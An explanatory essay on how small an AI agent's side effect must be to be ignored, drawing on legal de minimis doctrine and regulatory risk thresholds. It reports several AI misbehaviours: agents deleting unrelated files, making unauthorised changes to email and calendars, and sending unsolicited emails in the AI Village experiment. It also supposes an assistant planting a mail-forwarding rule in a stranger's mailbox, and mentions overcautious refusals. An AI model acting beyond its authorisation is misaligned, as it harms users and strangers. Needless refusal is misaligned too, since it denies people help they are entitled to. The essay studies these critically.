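# De minimis thresholds: which tiny effects may an AI agent ignore?

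## What does it mean to ignore an effect because it is small?

*De minimis* describes things too small to take into account. The term comes from the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Courts use it to dismiss complaints about trivial wrongs, and risk regulators use it to leave very slight dangers unregulated. Auditors apply a similar idea when they let a small error in a company's accounts stand. All of them rely on a threshold, a level below which they leave an effect or a risk out of the decision.

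AI agents raise the same problem. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts on a person's behalf, such as by sending email, editing files or spending money. Its actions change many things besides the one its user wanted changed, most of them only slightly, and somebody has to decide which of those changes the agent may ignore.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes and that is not part of its task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, uses the term more broadly. Its examples include sending emails, deleting files, widening access to a system, and even writing text, since that may use up the user's time and money. They also include buying tickets, which is the task itself for a travel agent. Under the narrower definition, a purchase is a side effect only when it goes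 beyond what the user asked for.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, introduces the term "harmful success" for runs in which the agent does what the user wanted but also does something harmful, such as deleting unrelated files. A user who sees that the task succeeded may not check for side effects.

Office work produces milder cases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change a model made with the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user wants a meeting that includes people from outside the organisation moved to 11 o'clock, and the model errs if it sends them new invitations that nobody requested. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and one that outsiders could see in 7.6% of all runs. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude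 Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. Apart from some exempt bookkeeping changes, unauthorised changes also count equally whatever their size, so an unrequested invitation that takes a second to read counts the same as the cancellation of a whole series of meetings.

The running example is an invented case of this kind. A booking assistant reserves tables, rooms and appointments. With every booking it sends one unnecessary message, perhaps a second confirmation to a receptionist. Reading it takes that stranger one second.

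### Small in what respect?

The needless message is certain to take a second of someone's time. Other effects of a booking are improbable but large. Suppose one booking in a million goes wrong and strands a guest for a million seconds, or about 278 hours. Suppose also that in one booking in a million, the assistant leaves out a note about an allergy and a guest dies, losing a billion seconds of life, or about 32 years. Which of these effects the assistant ignores depends on whether the cutoff applies to an effect's size, its probability, or the two multiplied together.

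| Possible effect of one booking | Probability × size | Cutoff on size: under 1 minute | Cutoff on probability: under 1 in 100,000 | Cutoff on the product: under 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads a needless message | 1 × 1 second = 1 second | ignored | counted | ignored |
| A guest is stranded for 278 hours | 1 in a million × 1 million seconds = 1 second | counted | ignored | ignored |
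| A guest dies | 1 in a million × 1 billion seconds = 1,000 seconds | counted | ignored | counted |

A *de minimis* risk is a possible harm that someone leaves out of a decision because it falls below a cutoff of the second or third type. Writers on risk disagree about which type to use. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) contrasts Martin Peterson, who applies the cutoff to probability alone, with Joseph Fiksel, who applies it to probability times severity. The two cutoffs treat the death in the bottom row differently. A cutoff on probability alone excludes it along with the stranded guest, although the death is a thousand times worse.

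Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, lists the probability of a harm, its severity and the number of people affected as separate factors. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer. Claude may grant other requests even if most of the people asking mean ill, because they could do little damage or because the benefit to everyone else is so large. A probability of one in a million is therefore not enough on its own to justify ignoring a harm.

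### Ignoring a risk and accepting it

A patient may accept a high risk of unpleasant side effects from a medicine because the expected benefit is greater. Lundgren and Stefánsson contrast this with a *de minimis* rule, which removes a risk before deliberation begins. Since nobody weighs an ignored risk against anything, it should be small, even though an accepted risk can be very large.

The difference matters for the booking assistant. If its designers weighed the needless message, they would find that it wastes one second and has no benefit, and they would remove it by deleting a line of code. The message remains only because nobody weighs it. The designers can be excused for not looking for an effect this small, but once they have noticed the message, the smallness of its effect is no reason to keep it.

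Whoever sets a cutoff at five seconds must first judge what a great many five-second losses add up to. In doing so, that person accepts the total loss, and the agent then ignores each small loss without assessing it.

### Why an agent needs a cutoff

No act has zero effect. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online reference article on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of a twitch of the thumb, which sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert an infinitesimal force on atoms at the far side of the galaxy. If an agent is instructed to affect as few things as possible and models the world in enough detail, every act open to it will affect everything in the future that it could reach. Every act then gets the same score, so the instruction no longer favours a careful act over a reckless one.

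Looking for effects also uses resources. To estimate how a booking will affect other people, the assistant has to compute, which takes money and the user's time and has side effects that the assistant could estimate in turn. Warning the user takes time too. If the assistant reports that its message will take one second of a stranger's time, and the user spends five seconds reading the report, the report takes more time than the message.

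Frequent reports also tire the people who read them. OpenAI considers it impractical to require confirmation of every step, and warns that repeated requests about trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests probably concern safe commands, so the percentage proves little by itself. An experiment provides stronger evidence. Paid testers were shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and about 17% blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a product that asks less often, but the decline is what one would expect if OpenAI's warning is right.

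Excessive caution does harm even when people keep reading what the agent writes. Anthropic counts it as a failure when Claude refuses a reasonable request by citing a highly unlikely harm, or asks more questions than a simple task needs. These are practical reasons for having some cutoff. Whether they justify one in theory is a separate dispute, and Lundgren and Stefánsson deny that a properly applied cutoff would save any effort.

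### Expected utility has no cutoff

The standard theory of rational choice does not supply the missing number. According to that theory an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

*EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ*

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its value. Suppose the assistant can choose a cheaper hotel that is certain to save the user $10 but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $2,000 loss. If dollars stand in for utility, the cheaper hotel is better by 10 − 0.000001 × 2,000, or $9.998. The risk subtracts a fifth of a cent, which is too little to change the choice but is still counted. If the possible loss were $20 million, the same probability would subtract $20, and the assistant should choose the more expensive hotel. If there is no limit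 to how bad an outcome can be, any probability above zero can reverse a choice.

In an anecdote on Arbital, someone at a whiteboard proposed penalizing an agent's impact on the world with a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. The penalty in those universes would be enormous, so an agent built to that formula would have spent all its effort making infinitesimal probabilities even smaller instead of doing its task.

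### One second or 278 hours?

If the booking assistant becomes popular and handles a million bookings a day, its needless messages take up a million seconds of strangers' time each day. That is about 278 hours, or nearly 35 eight-hour working days. Each message still takes only one second, so whether the effect is small depends on whether we count one message or the whole day's messages.

Both figures are correct, but for different units of account. The unit of account is whatever the cutoff applies to, which can be one act, one day's acts, one agent, or all copies of a model together. The table's one-minute cutoff allows all million messages if it applies to each message separately, but it stops the assistant after about sixty if it applies to a day's messages together.

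Aggregation means adding up effects over acts, people, time or agents before judging their size. The sum can also vary much more widely when copies of one model all make the same mistake. A designer who aggregates can set a total allowance, the largest sum of ignored effects that is tolerable over a stated population and period. For example, an allowance of ten hours of strangers' time a day for all bookings together would be 36,000 seconds, enough to send the message with about one booking in 28. The allowance has to cover all bookings together because ten hours a day for each customer would be too much to serve as a useful limit.

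People already set limits of this form on their own money. In an example from OpenAI, an assistant arranging a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget for the whole trip, so it cannot exceed the limit through many small purchases. The user can agree to that figure, but strangers who read needless messages have no chance to agree to a limit on them. OpenAI tells its models to favour methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible, but it sets no numerical limit on the disruption.

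Whether a risk counts as negligible can depend on the size of the group considered, even when the risk to each person stays the same. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk that is negligible for each local group but not for the population those groups make up. Suppose 5 million people live in 5,000 towns of 1,000, and a chemical gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. In each town, the chance that anyone will die is about one in a thousand. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance that nobody dies is below 1%.

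Judging each agent separately can also go wrong when one agent would do the other's work. Arbital describes two agents, each ready to take over the whole task if the other fails to act. Each compares the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Since the other agent would have done almost the same, each calculates that its own impact is close to zero, even though together they may have changed a great deal.

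Software gives us a good argument for using the larger unit. The booking assistant's designers make one decision about its messages, and the program repeats it a million times a day. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude, describing its answers as "more like policies than individual choices", and recommends imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same request. That exercise deals with the mix of good and bad intentions among users, not with adding up tiny effects, but the reasoning carries over. If the choice is a policy, its effect is the total across every case the policy covers.

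The objection is that no stranger loses 278 hours, because the loss is spread across a million people at one second each. In the table's stranded guest example, about one guest a day loses 278 hours across a million bookings. The two daily totals are equal, but many people would still think the guest's loss much worse. Anyone who thinks so cannot compare the two harms just by adding up the time lost across people.

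A real dispute of this sort arose at Christmas 2025. AI Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. The organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, responded furiously in public, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." The software developer Simon Willison objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it (*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, 2025). Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, answered that the time lost would be "pretty minimal", though by then he had told the agents to send no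 more unsolicited email.

Binksmith was probably right about the time, even in aggregate, since a few hundred emails at half a minute each come to a few hours. But Pike was angry about receiving machine-made gratitude at all, and a cutoff measured in seconds would not have accounted for that, whether it applied to one email or to all of them.

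## When do courts treat a wrong as too small to act on?

People argued about both how much time the AI Village emails took up and whether anyone should have sent them at all. Courts face both questions when a defendant argues that a wrong was too small to deserve a remedy. Judges have never agreed on a numerical threshold, but their decisions show which losses they add together and which they refuse to treat as small.

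### One maxim, several uses

The maxim *de minimis non curat lex* is apparently a late medieval variation on an older saying about the praetor, a Roman magistrate, according to Miller's *De Minimis Non Curat Lex* (2024). Miller also thinks the maxim is untrue, since a good deal of law deals only with little things.

The maxim is best known as a way to save time. A trial over a few cents costs the court and the parties more than any remedy is worth, and it delays other hearings. In *Troester v. Starbucks Corporation* (2018), a California Supreme Court case about unpaid wages, one judge cited a 1939 ruling that an eight-cent difference in interest was too small to justify a trial.

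Judges also use the maxim to interpret statutes. In an early Canadian drugs case, chemists found heroin in a man's trouser pockets, in an amount invisible to the naked eye. The judge could not believe that Parliament had meant to punish possession in "what otherwise were empty pockets", so he concluded that the man had not broken the law and acquitted him.

A third use of the maxim is to excuse someone who has plainly broken a rule. The usual authority is *The Reward* (1818), in which the English admiralty judge Sir William Scott said that a court could overlook a trifling breach if the public would hardly suffer even if the practice continued. Scott's condition is stricter than the maxim because it depends on what would happen if people went on doing the same thing, so a breach that is harmless once may still fail the test. The booking assistant's one-second message would pass if the court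 considered it alone, but would be much less likely to pass if the court considered a million of them a day.

### Is a trivial breach a breach at all?

Canadian lawyers disagree about whether the maxim can excuse a crime that the statute clearly covers. Assault in Canada includes any intentional use of force without consent, so the definition unambiguously covers even a poke in the chest. Some trial courts have applied the maxim as a defence to theft, obstruction of justice and other charges, but the Supreme Court of Canada has never confirmed that they may.

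The legal scholar Steve Coughlan argues in *Why De Minimis Should Not Be a Defence* (2018) that courts should not accept the triviality of an offence as a defence. He accepts the de minimis maxim as a guide to reading statutes, but thinks that using it as a defence lets a judge override the prosecutor's decision to bring the case. He compares the defence to a constitutional exemption, in which a judge spares one defendant from a law that stays in force for everyone else. The Supreme Court of Canada has rejected such exemptions. Coughlan adds that a judge who finds the offence trivial can grant an absolute discharge, which imposes no punishment and does not count as a conviction.

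Colton Fehr replies in *Why De Minimis is a Defence* that a discharge is worse for the defendant than an acquittal, because the finding of guilt remains. The federal police keep it on record for a year, and provincial forces may keep it longer. If an employer or a border officer asks whether a court has ever found the person guilty, the truthful answer is yes. Fehr therefore wants the judge to compare the harm of the offence with what a finding of guilt would do to the defendant, and to halt the case if the effect on the defendant would be grossly out of proportion to the harm of the offence.

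Fehr has the stronger argument about discharges, but his test is whether an offence matters less than the consequences of punishing it, not whether the offence is small. He concedes that the test would seldom help people who already have a criminal record, since one more entry would do them little new harm. Two people could therefore give the same poke, and only the one with a clean record would avoid a finding of guilt. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's terms, Fehr's judge weighs the offence rather than ignoring it.

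Section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code of 1962, drafted by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes model laws, requires a court to dismiss a prosecution on any of three grounds. The first is that the conduct falls within a customary tolerance, provided that the person affected has not expressly objected and the tolerance is consistent with the purpose of the law. The second is that the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the law is meant to prevent, or did so only to an extent "too trivial to warrant the condemnation of conviction". The third is that other extenuating facts put the conduct outside anything the legislature can reasonably have had in mind, and a judge who relies on this ground must give written reasons. A few states, including New Jersey and Hawaii, have adopted versions of the section.

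A legislature that enacts such a section removes much of Coughlan's objection, because the legislature itself gives judges the power to excuse trifles. The provision on customary tolerance also suits small intrusions by software. Most people put up with an unnecessary confirmation email, and under such a rule the sender could rely on their tolerance until somebody objected. Van Rossum's one-word reply to the AI Village agents would have counted as an objection and ended the tolerance in his case.

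In copyright, courts have gone further and held that trivial copying is lawful. Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz trace the *de minimis* defence to *Webb v. Powers* (1847) in the first empirical study of its use in American copyright cases. The publisher of a botanical reference book had sued over a rival book that took 20 of its 148 definitions, about 156 words. The court refused to stop the rival's sale, and the official who had compared the books for the court found the copied parts too insignificant to matter legally. In 2001 a federal appeals court said that people who photocopy a friend's letter, and waiters who sing "Happy Birthday" at a customer's table, do not infringe copyright because the copying is trivial. It rejected the idea that they break the law and escape only because lawsuits are expensive.

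Silbey and Zyontz expected the defence to succeed more often in the internet age, when people copy constantly, mostly in trivial ways. Defendants do plead it more often, but not with more success. According to the study, one reason is that some courts confuse the defence with a more complicated test of whether two works are substantially similar, which prolongs cases they could dismiss at the outset.

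Silbey and Zyontz add that whether AI systems make only *de minimis* copies of the works they are trained on could determine the technology's success or failure. The answer depends largely on what the copy is compared with. If a developer copies one photograph into a training set of a hundred million, it has copied the entire photograph, but that photograph is a negligible part of the training set.

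### Small benefits and excessive costs

In 1979, in a case between Alabama Power and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explained when government agencies may exempt small cases from the rules they enforce. The Clean Air Act required a permit review for new and modified plants in areas with clean air. The EPA had excused sources from the main parts of that review if they emitted less than 50 tons of any pollutant a year. It expected about 2,400 applications from such sources, and argued that reviewing them would cost far more than the "relatively insignificant" reduction in pollution was worth.

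The court sent the exemption back to the agency. It held that most statutes let an agency exempt cases where regulation would achieve almost nothing, but that the agency must prove the benefit would be that small. If regulation would do some good but the agency considers it too expensive, the agency can exempt the case only if the statute allows it to weigh costs against benefits.

The EPA had described an exemption based on cost as if it were an exemption for trifles, so it was accepting an effect while claiming to ignore it. Its own estimate also shows why the label was doubtful. If 2,400 sources each emitted just under 50 tons a year, together they would emit almost 120,000 tons. The true total was presumably lower, but the court did not need to work it out, because the agency had not shown that the benefit was trivial.

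The Act required permits only for major sources, but it also limited the total increase in sulphur dioxide and particulates in each clean-air area. Emissions from small sources counted towards that limit, and states had to correct any breach, whoever had caused it. As Senator Gary Hart pointed out, sulphur dioxide has the same effects whether it comes from one large source or a thousand small ones. A regulator can exempt small sources from permits if someone still measures the total pollution in the air.

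Courts have since upheld some exemptions of this kind. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the EPA to exempt minor sources of particulate pollution around Phoenix because nothing in the Clean Air Act explicitly prohibited the exemption. But a legislature can rule out such exemptions, as the D.C. Circuit found in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a case about dyes that carried a minute risk of cancer.

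### Adding up a company's small acts

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed aggregation directly in *Wisconsin v. Wrigley* (1992). A federal statute barred states from taxing the income of an out-of-state company whose only business in the state was soliciting orders. Wrigley, the gum maker, had sales representatives in Wisconsin who did a little more than that. They kept a stock of gum so they could replace stale gum in shops for free. Occasionally they also filled a display rack with gum from their cars, and the shop later paid for it.

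Wrigley argued that all this was trivial. The sales from the cars came to several hundred dollars a year, or, by its figure, 0.00007% of its annual sales in Wisconsin. (The percentage is probably a slip, since it would imply annual Wisconsin sales of hundreds of millions of dollars.) The Court agreed that the maxim applied, even though the statute used the word "only", because the maxim is part of the background to every law unless the legislature indicates otherwise. It declined to decide whether any one of the activities was trivial by itself, but held that "taken together, they clearly are not".

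Two other parts of the Court's reasoning matter as much as adding the activities together. The Court measured smallness by the purpose of the statute, so it asked whether the activities gave Wrigley a more than trivial extra connection with Wisconsin. Their share of the company's sales did not settle that question. The Court also stressed that the representatives replaced stale gum regularly, as a matter of company policy. Three dissenting justices saw the replacements as the ordinary courtesy of a salesperson who happened to be in the shop. The majority answered that Wrigley had deliberately chosen to use its sales force this way, and that several thousand dollars' worth "is a lot of chewing gum". This reasoning would readily apply to the booking assistant, because its designers made the decision about the second confirmation once, for every booking.

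### Minutes of unpaid work

Disputes over wages provide the most detailed law on small losses that recur. American federal law requires employers to pay for overtime, but in 1946 the Supreme Court said employers could disregard "a few seconds or minutes" beyond the scheduled hours. The case concerned the time workers spent walking to their places in an eight-acre pottery plant. A later federal regulation limits the exception to uncertain periods that an employer cannot practically record. An employer may not leave out any part, "however small", of a worker's fixed or regular hours.

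The Ninth Circuit's *Lindow v. United States* (1984) set out three factors that many federal courts have used since:

- how difficult it would be, as a practical matter, to record the extra time;
- how much time it amounts to in aggregate;
- how regularly the employee does the extra work.

To illustrate the second factor, the court said it would be capricious to pay one worker $50 for a single week's work while refusing another who had earned $1 a week for 50 weeks. In effect, the court considered the size of the worker's whole claim rather than the amount for each day.

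The workers in *Lindow* still lost. They operated hydroelectric dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers and usually came in about 15 minutes early. They spent an average of seven or eight minutes a day reading the log book and exchanging information with the outgoing shift. At 7.5 minutes a day and 240 working days a year, that comes to 90 hours over three years. This overstates the unpaid time, because the workers did not always do these tasks before their shift, and they spent some of the early minutes drinking coffee and talking. The Ninth Circuit conceded that the aggregate claim "may be substantial" but still called it *de minimis*, because the work was irregular and would have been hard for the employer to record.

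The California Supreme Court reached a different result in *Troester*. Douglas Troester was a shift supervisor at Starbucks, whose software made him clock out before he sent the day's sales data to headquarters. He then set the alarm, locked the door and walked his colleagues to their cars. The work took four to ten minutes a day. Over 17 months it added up to 12 hours and 50 minutes, or $102.67 at the minimum wage of $8 an hour. The court said this was enough to pay a utility bill or a month of bus fares.

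The two courts applied different laws. California requires payment for "all hours worked" and protects rest breaks of only ten minutes, so it is hard to argue that a few minutes are trivial under state law. The California Supreme Court also criticised the reasons behind the federal rule. It saw no reason for the employee alone to bear the burden when time is difficult to record, since the employer is better placed to find a solution, such as reorganising the work, as Starbucks apparently did in the end, or estimating the time from a survey. Phones and computers have also made time easier to record than it was with the punch clocks of 1946. Class actions, in which one lawsuit combines the claims of many people, have weakened the argument that small sums are not worth a court's time. As an example, the court cited a case over a surcharge of four cents a gallon on petrol.

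A Tenth Circuit case (1998) shows how a few unpaid minutes a day can add up to a large sum across a whole workforce. The trial court found that workers at a Monfort meat plant in Greeley, Colorado, spent ten minutes a day on unpaid tasks before and after their shifts. According to *Lindow*, most courts had treated about ten minutes as *de minimis*. The trial court refused to do so and ordered the company to stop withholding $1,570,019.34 in overtime.

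*Troester* did not abolish the excuse altogether. A month later, the California Supreme Court reworded its conclusion to cover "regularly reoccurring activities" and left open how to treat work that is very brief or irregular. In a separate opinion, Justice Kruger suggested that the excuse might still apply when a software fault occasionally delays an employee's log-in by two or three minutes, or when an employee answers a customer's question while waiting for a lift home. Federal law keeps its broader exception, and the Ninth Circuit (2024) rejected an argument that it no longer applied to overtime claims.

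The difficulty of recording small effects is a weak excuse for an AI agent, whose software can easily log every message it sends. But Justice Cuéllar, also writing separately in *Troester*, warned that if employers had to pay for every fraction of a second, they would have a reason to watch their workers constantly. He proposed asking, among other things, whether a person could perceive the moment in question. The same worry about surveillance applies to effects on strangers. A designer can count the messages that an assistant sends, but would have to monitor the receptionists who receive them to find out how long each one spends reading.

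*Troester* also discusses small errors that cancel out. In an earlier case, a sweet company rounded its employees' clock times to the nearest tenth of an hour, so 7:58 and 8:02 both became 8:00. A California appeals court was willing to accept this if the rounding was neutral and did not leave employees underpaid over time. A single rounding could remove up to three minutes from an employee's recorded time, about as long as some of Troester's tasks took. But neutral rounding adds time as often as it removes it, while Troester's unpaid minutes always benefited Starbucks. The needless confirmations are like those minutes, because none of them saves the receptionist any time to make up for the time the others take.

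### Two European thresholds that add before they measure

American judges usually decide what to add together after a dispute has begun. Two European Union rules say so in advance.

The first concerns state aid. EU countries must normally get the European Commission's approval before they subsidise a business, and small subsidies are exempt. A regulation in force since January 2024 sets the ceiling at €300,000 from one member state to a "single undertaking" over any period of three years. The previous ceiling was €200,000. A single undertaking includes companies that one of them controls, for example through a majority of the voting rights. A group with ten subsidiaries in one country therefore has one allowance of €300,000, and cannot collect ten by applying under ten names. (Customs exemptions for cheap parcels and laws against splitting payments have to deal with the same trick.)

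The three-year period is rolling, so for each new grant the authority has to check what the group has already received. Suppose the group has received €280,000 and applies for another €30,000. That would take the total to €310,000, and the exemption would cover none of the new grant, not even the first €20,000. To make these checks practical, the regulation requires grants made from 2026 onwards to appear in a central register.

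The ceiling still applies only to the total one recipient gets from one country. It doesn't limit how much a government gives out in small subsidies overall, so a government could give €300,000 each to 1,000 unrelated companies, €300 million altogether, without any of them exceeding the ceiling. A group that operates in several countries can also use the allowance in each.

The other rule does take account of what unrelated companies do. EU law prohibits agreements that appreciably restrict competition, and the Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance (2014) explains which agreements it considers too small to do so. The limit is a combined market share of 10% if the parties compete with each other, or 15% for each party if they do not. If parallel networks of similar agreements together close a market to newcomers, both limits fall to 5%. The Commission considers this unlikely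 if the networks cover less than 30% of the market.

Suppose a brewer with 12% of a national beer market signs contracts requiring pubs to sell only its beer, and each pub has a small share of its own market. On its own, the brewer is below the 15% limit. But if its rivals sign similar contracts until the networks cover half the market and a new brewer can hardly find a pub to sell to, the limit drops to 5%. The first brewer then loses its protection, although it has changed nothing. This does not make its contracts illegal, but the Commission may now examine them.

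This threshold is unusual because it depends on the conduct of others. It suits harms that only many parties together can cause, but it is hard to apply, since a company must know what its competitors are doing before it can tell whether its own share is small enough. The designers of a single AI agent would have the same difficulty. They can count their own agent's messages, but they may not know how many other assistants write to the same receptionist.

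### Wrongs with no minimum size

The competition notice does not protect agreements whose object is to restrict competition, such as price-fixing between rivals, however small the parties' market share. In other fields too, some kinds of wrong have no threshold.

The clearest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). New York law required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings, normally for a single payment of $1. Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building and later discovered a cable less than half an inch thick running along its roof for more than 30 feet, with some small fittings and two metal boxes. The dissenting justices estimated that the equipment took up about an eighth of a cubic foot. The majority replied that the boxes alone took up more than one and a half cubic feet, but said the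 amount of space made no difference.

Under the US Constitution, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property. The U.S. Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation of land is a taking, however small the occupation and however useful its purpose. Size matters only when a court decides how much the owner should receive. Loretto, the owner in that case, could therefore prove a taking and still receive very little money.

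The majority reasoned mainly that an owner whose property a stranger permanently occupies loses both the right to keep others out of that space and all use of it. A rule based on size would also be hard to apply. Nearly everyone would agree that the state takes property if it makes landlords accept other people's swimming pools on their roofs, and the Court saw no principled place to draw a line between a pool and a cable. It added that the New York law would require landlords to accept further installations, so a small occupation might be the first of several. A rule without a minimum is also easy to enforce here, because anyone can see whether a cable is fixed to a wall.

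The rule in Loretto applies only to permanent intrusions. When an intrusion is temporary, the Court weighs several factors. It had earlier allowed California to make a shopping centre admit people collecting signatures for a petition. A crowd of petitioners takes up far more room than Loretto's cable, but only temporarily.

Silbey and Zyontz likewise observe that courts seem less willing to accept a *de minimis* defence in cases about trespass, land and the duties of trustees than in cases about nuisance or defamation. An AI agent that handles someone's money is in a position much like a trustee's. A client whose trustee has secretly kept one dollar has lost very little, but now has a reason to doubt everything else the trustee does.

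Suppose the booking assistant, while arranging a meeting, leaves a rule in a stranger's mailbox that forwards every future message to its own account. Although the rule takes up a few bytes and none of the stranger's time, it is much more like Loretto's cable than like a needless confirmation.

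## What level of risk have regulators treated as negligible?

Health and safety regulators have to decide in advance which risks are negligible, whereas courts usually decide whether a wrong was trivial after someone has sued. A food company, for example, needs to know what it may put in a product before anyone eats it. Many regulators have therefore set a numerical threshold. The best known is a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of getting cancer from a single source, such as one food additive.

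### From one in 100 million to one in a million

For most poisons, toxicologists assume a threshold dose below which the body suffers no harm. In the 1950s US officials could find no such threshold for carcinogens, and in 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned every food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

Carcinogens also get into food by accident, and for some of these the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set its limit at the lowest concentration chemists could detect. Joseph Rodricks (2019), who was a scientist at the agency, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that he found this odd. In the early 1970s the limit for aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that mould produces on peanuts, was 20 parts per billion. By 1972 chemists could detect 2 parts per billion. If the FDA had kept lowering the limit to match, it would have condemned much of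 the peanut crop because instruments had improved. The method could also permit more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one, if the potent one was harder to detect.

Nathan Mantel of the National Cancer Institute and his associate William Bryan had published an alternative in 1961. Animal experiments can measure only large risks, such as tumours in one animal out of ten. Mantel and Bryan therefore extended the curve relating dose to risk far below what experiments could measure, to estimate the dose that would add a lifetime risk of one in 100 million. They called that dose "virtually safe".

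The FDA proposed the same figure in 1973 for residues of carcinogenic drugs given to farm animals, and raised it to one in a million in 1977. The agency explained that the stricter level was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health", as quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a set of notes on its announcements. Rodricks credits the new figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer, and describes it as a policy choice rather than a scientific one. Hutt also dropped the word "virtually", saying the FDA did not permit doses that were only virtually safe.

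The agency also replaced Mantel and Bryan's curve with a straight-line model, in which half the dose carries half the risk all the way down to zero. Scientists had shown that the curve might underestimate the risk at low doses, while the straight line was more likely to overestimate it. A calculated risk of one in a million is therefore meant as an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower.

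Other agencies and countries copied the one-in-a-million figure. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that none of the agencies asked could document the origin of the figure they used.

### Whose risk is one in a million?

A cutoff on individual risk has to specify which individual. Matthew Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) lists the levels that US agencies were using and the people for whom they calculated them. The last column below converts each level to a lifetime risk, assuming a 70-year life.

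| Agency and hazard | Cutoff | Person it applies to | Lifetime risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): carcinogens from factories | 1 in a million over a lifetime | the most exposed person | 1 |
| EPA: abandoned waste sites | 1 in a million over a lifetime | someone with the highest exposure reasonably expected | 1 |
| FDA: carcinogenic food additives outside the Delaney Clause | 1 in a million over a lifetime | a consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 |
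| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): workplace carcinogens | about 1 in 1,000 over a working life | a worker exposed for a whole career | 1,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: prompt death in a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million a year | an average person living near the plant | 35 |

If the most exposed person is below the cutoff, everyone else is too. The FDA's choice gives less protection, since one consumer in ten eats more of the additive than the person in the calculation. An average for people near a reactor allows some of them to face more than the stated risk.

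The numbers also have different consequences. A factory that exceeds the EPA's level does not automatically break the law. The agency has to consider tighter limits, but since 1989 it has generally accepted risks of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person.

OSHA's much higher level comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision. The agency had tried to reduce benzene in workplaces as far as technology allowed, and the Court struck down its limit because OSHA had not first shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant. OSHA took one in a thousand as its benchmark, although the two examples differ by a factor of a million. According to *If Cumulative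 Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, the decision also gave other agencies a strong reason to calculate risks before regulating them.

Regulators do not all use one in a million as the threshold, even for cancer from food and water. In its guideline for drinking water, the World Health Organization treats an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 as a low concern, according to *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food*.

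All these cutoffs apply to one person at a time, so they do not limit how many people a hazard may reach. If each of about 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from the same chemical, the chemical would cause about 340 cancers over 70 years, or nearly five a year. The real number would be lower because most people are less exposed than the calculation assumes.

Engineers disregard far more probable events. Adler, who doubts that such cutoffs have any basis in ideal moral theory, cites levees designed to withstand a "100-year flood", one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Over 70 years, the chance of at least one flood that large is about 50%. A bigger flood is hardly negligible for people behind the levee, so this cutoff makes sense only as a decision about how much protection to buy.

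### Safety factors and untested chemicals

For additives that do not cause cancer, the FDA uses a safety factor instead of a probability. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does no observable harm to laboratory animals and divide it by 100. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats and that some people are more sensitive than others. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety factors to be considered* still prescribed a factor of 100 unless evidence justified a different one.

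Nobody can say what probability of harm remains after dividing by 100. Dividing by 200 or 1,000 would make harm even less likely, and Adler quotes Rodricks and colleagues, who call 100 "merely an accepted stopping point". It is still a cutoff, because the regulator stops once harm seems unlikely enough.

Toxicologists have also devised a cutoff for untested chemicals, called the threshold of toxicological concern. They use the doses at which tested chemicals cause harm to choose a dose so low that an untested chemical would very probably be harmless. The European Food Safety Authority sets this dose according to the chemical's structure, at 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day for the least worrying class and 0.0025 micrograms for chemicals whose structure suggests they may damage DNA.

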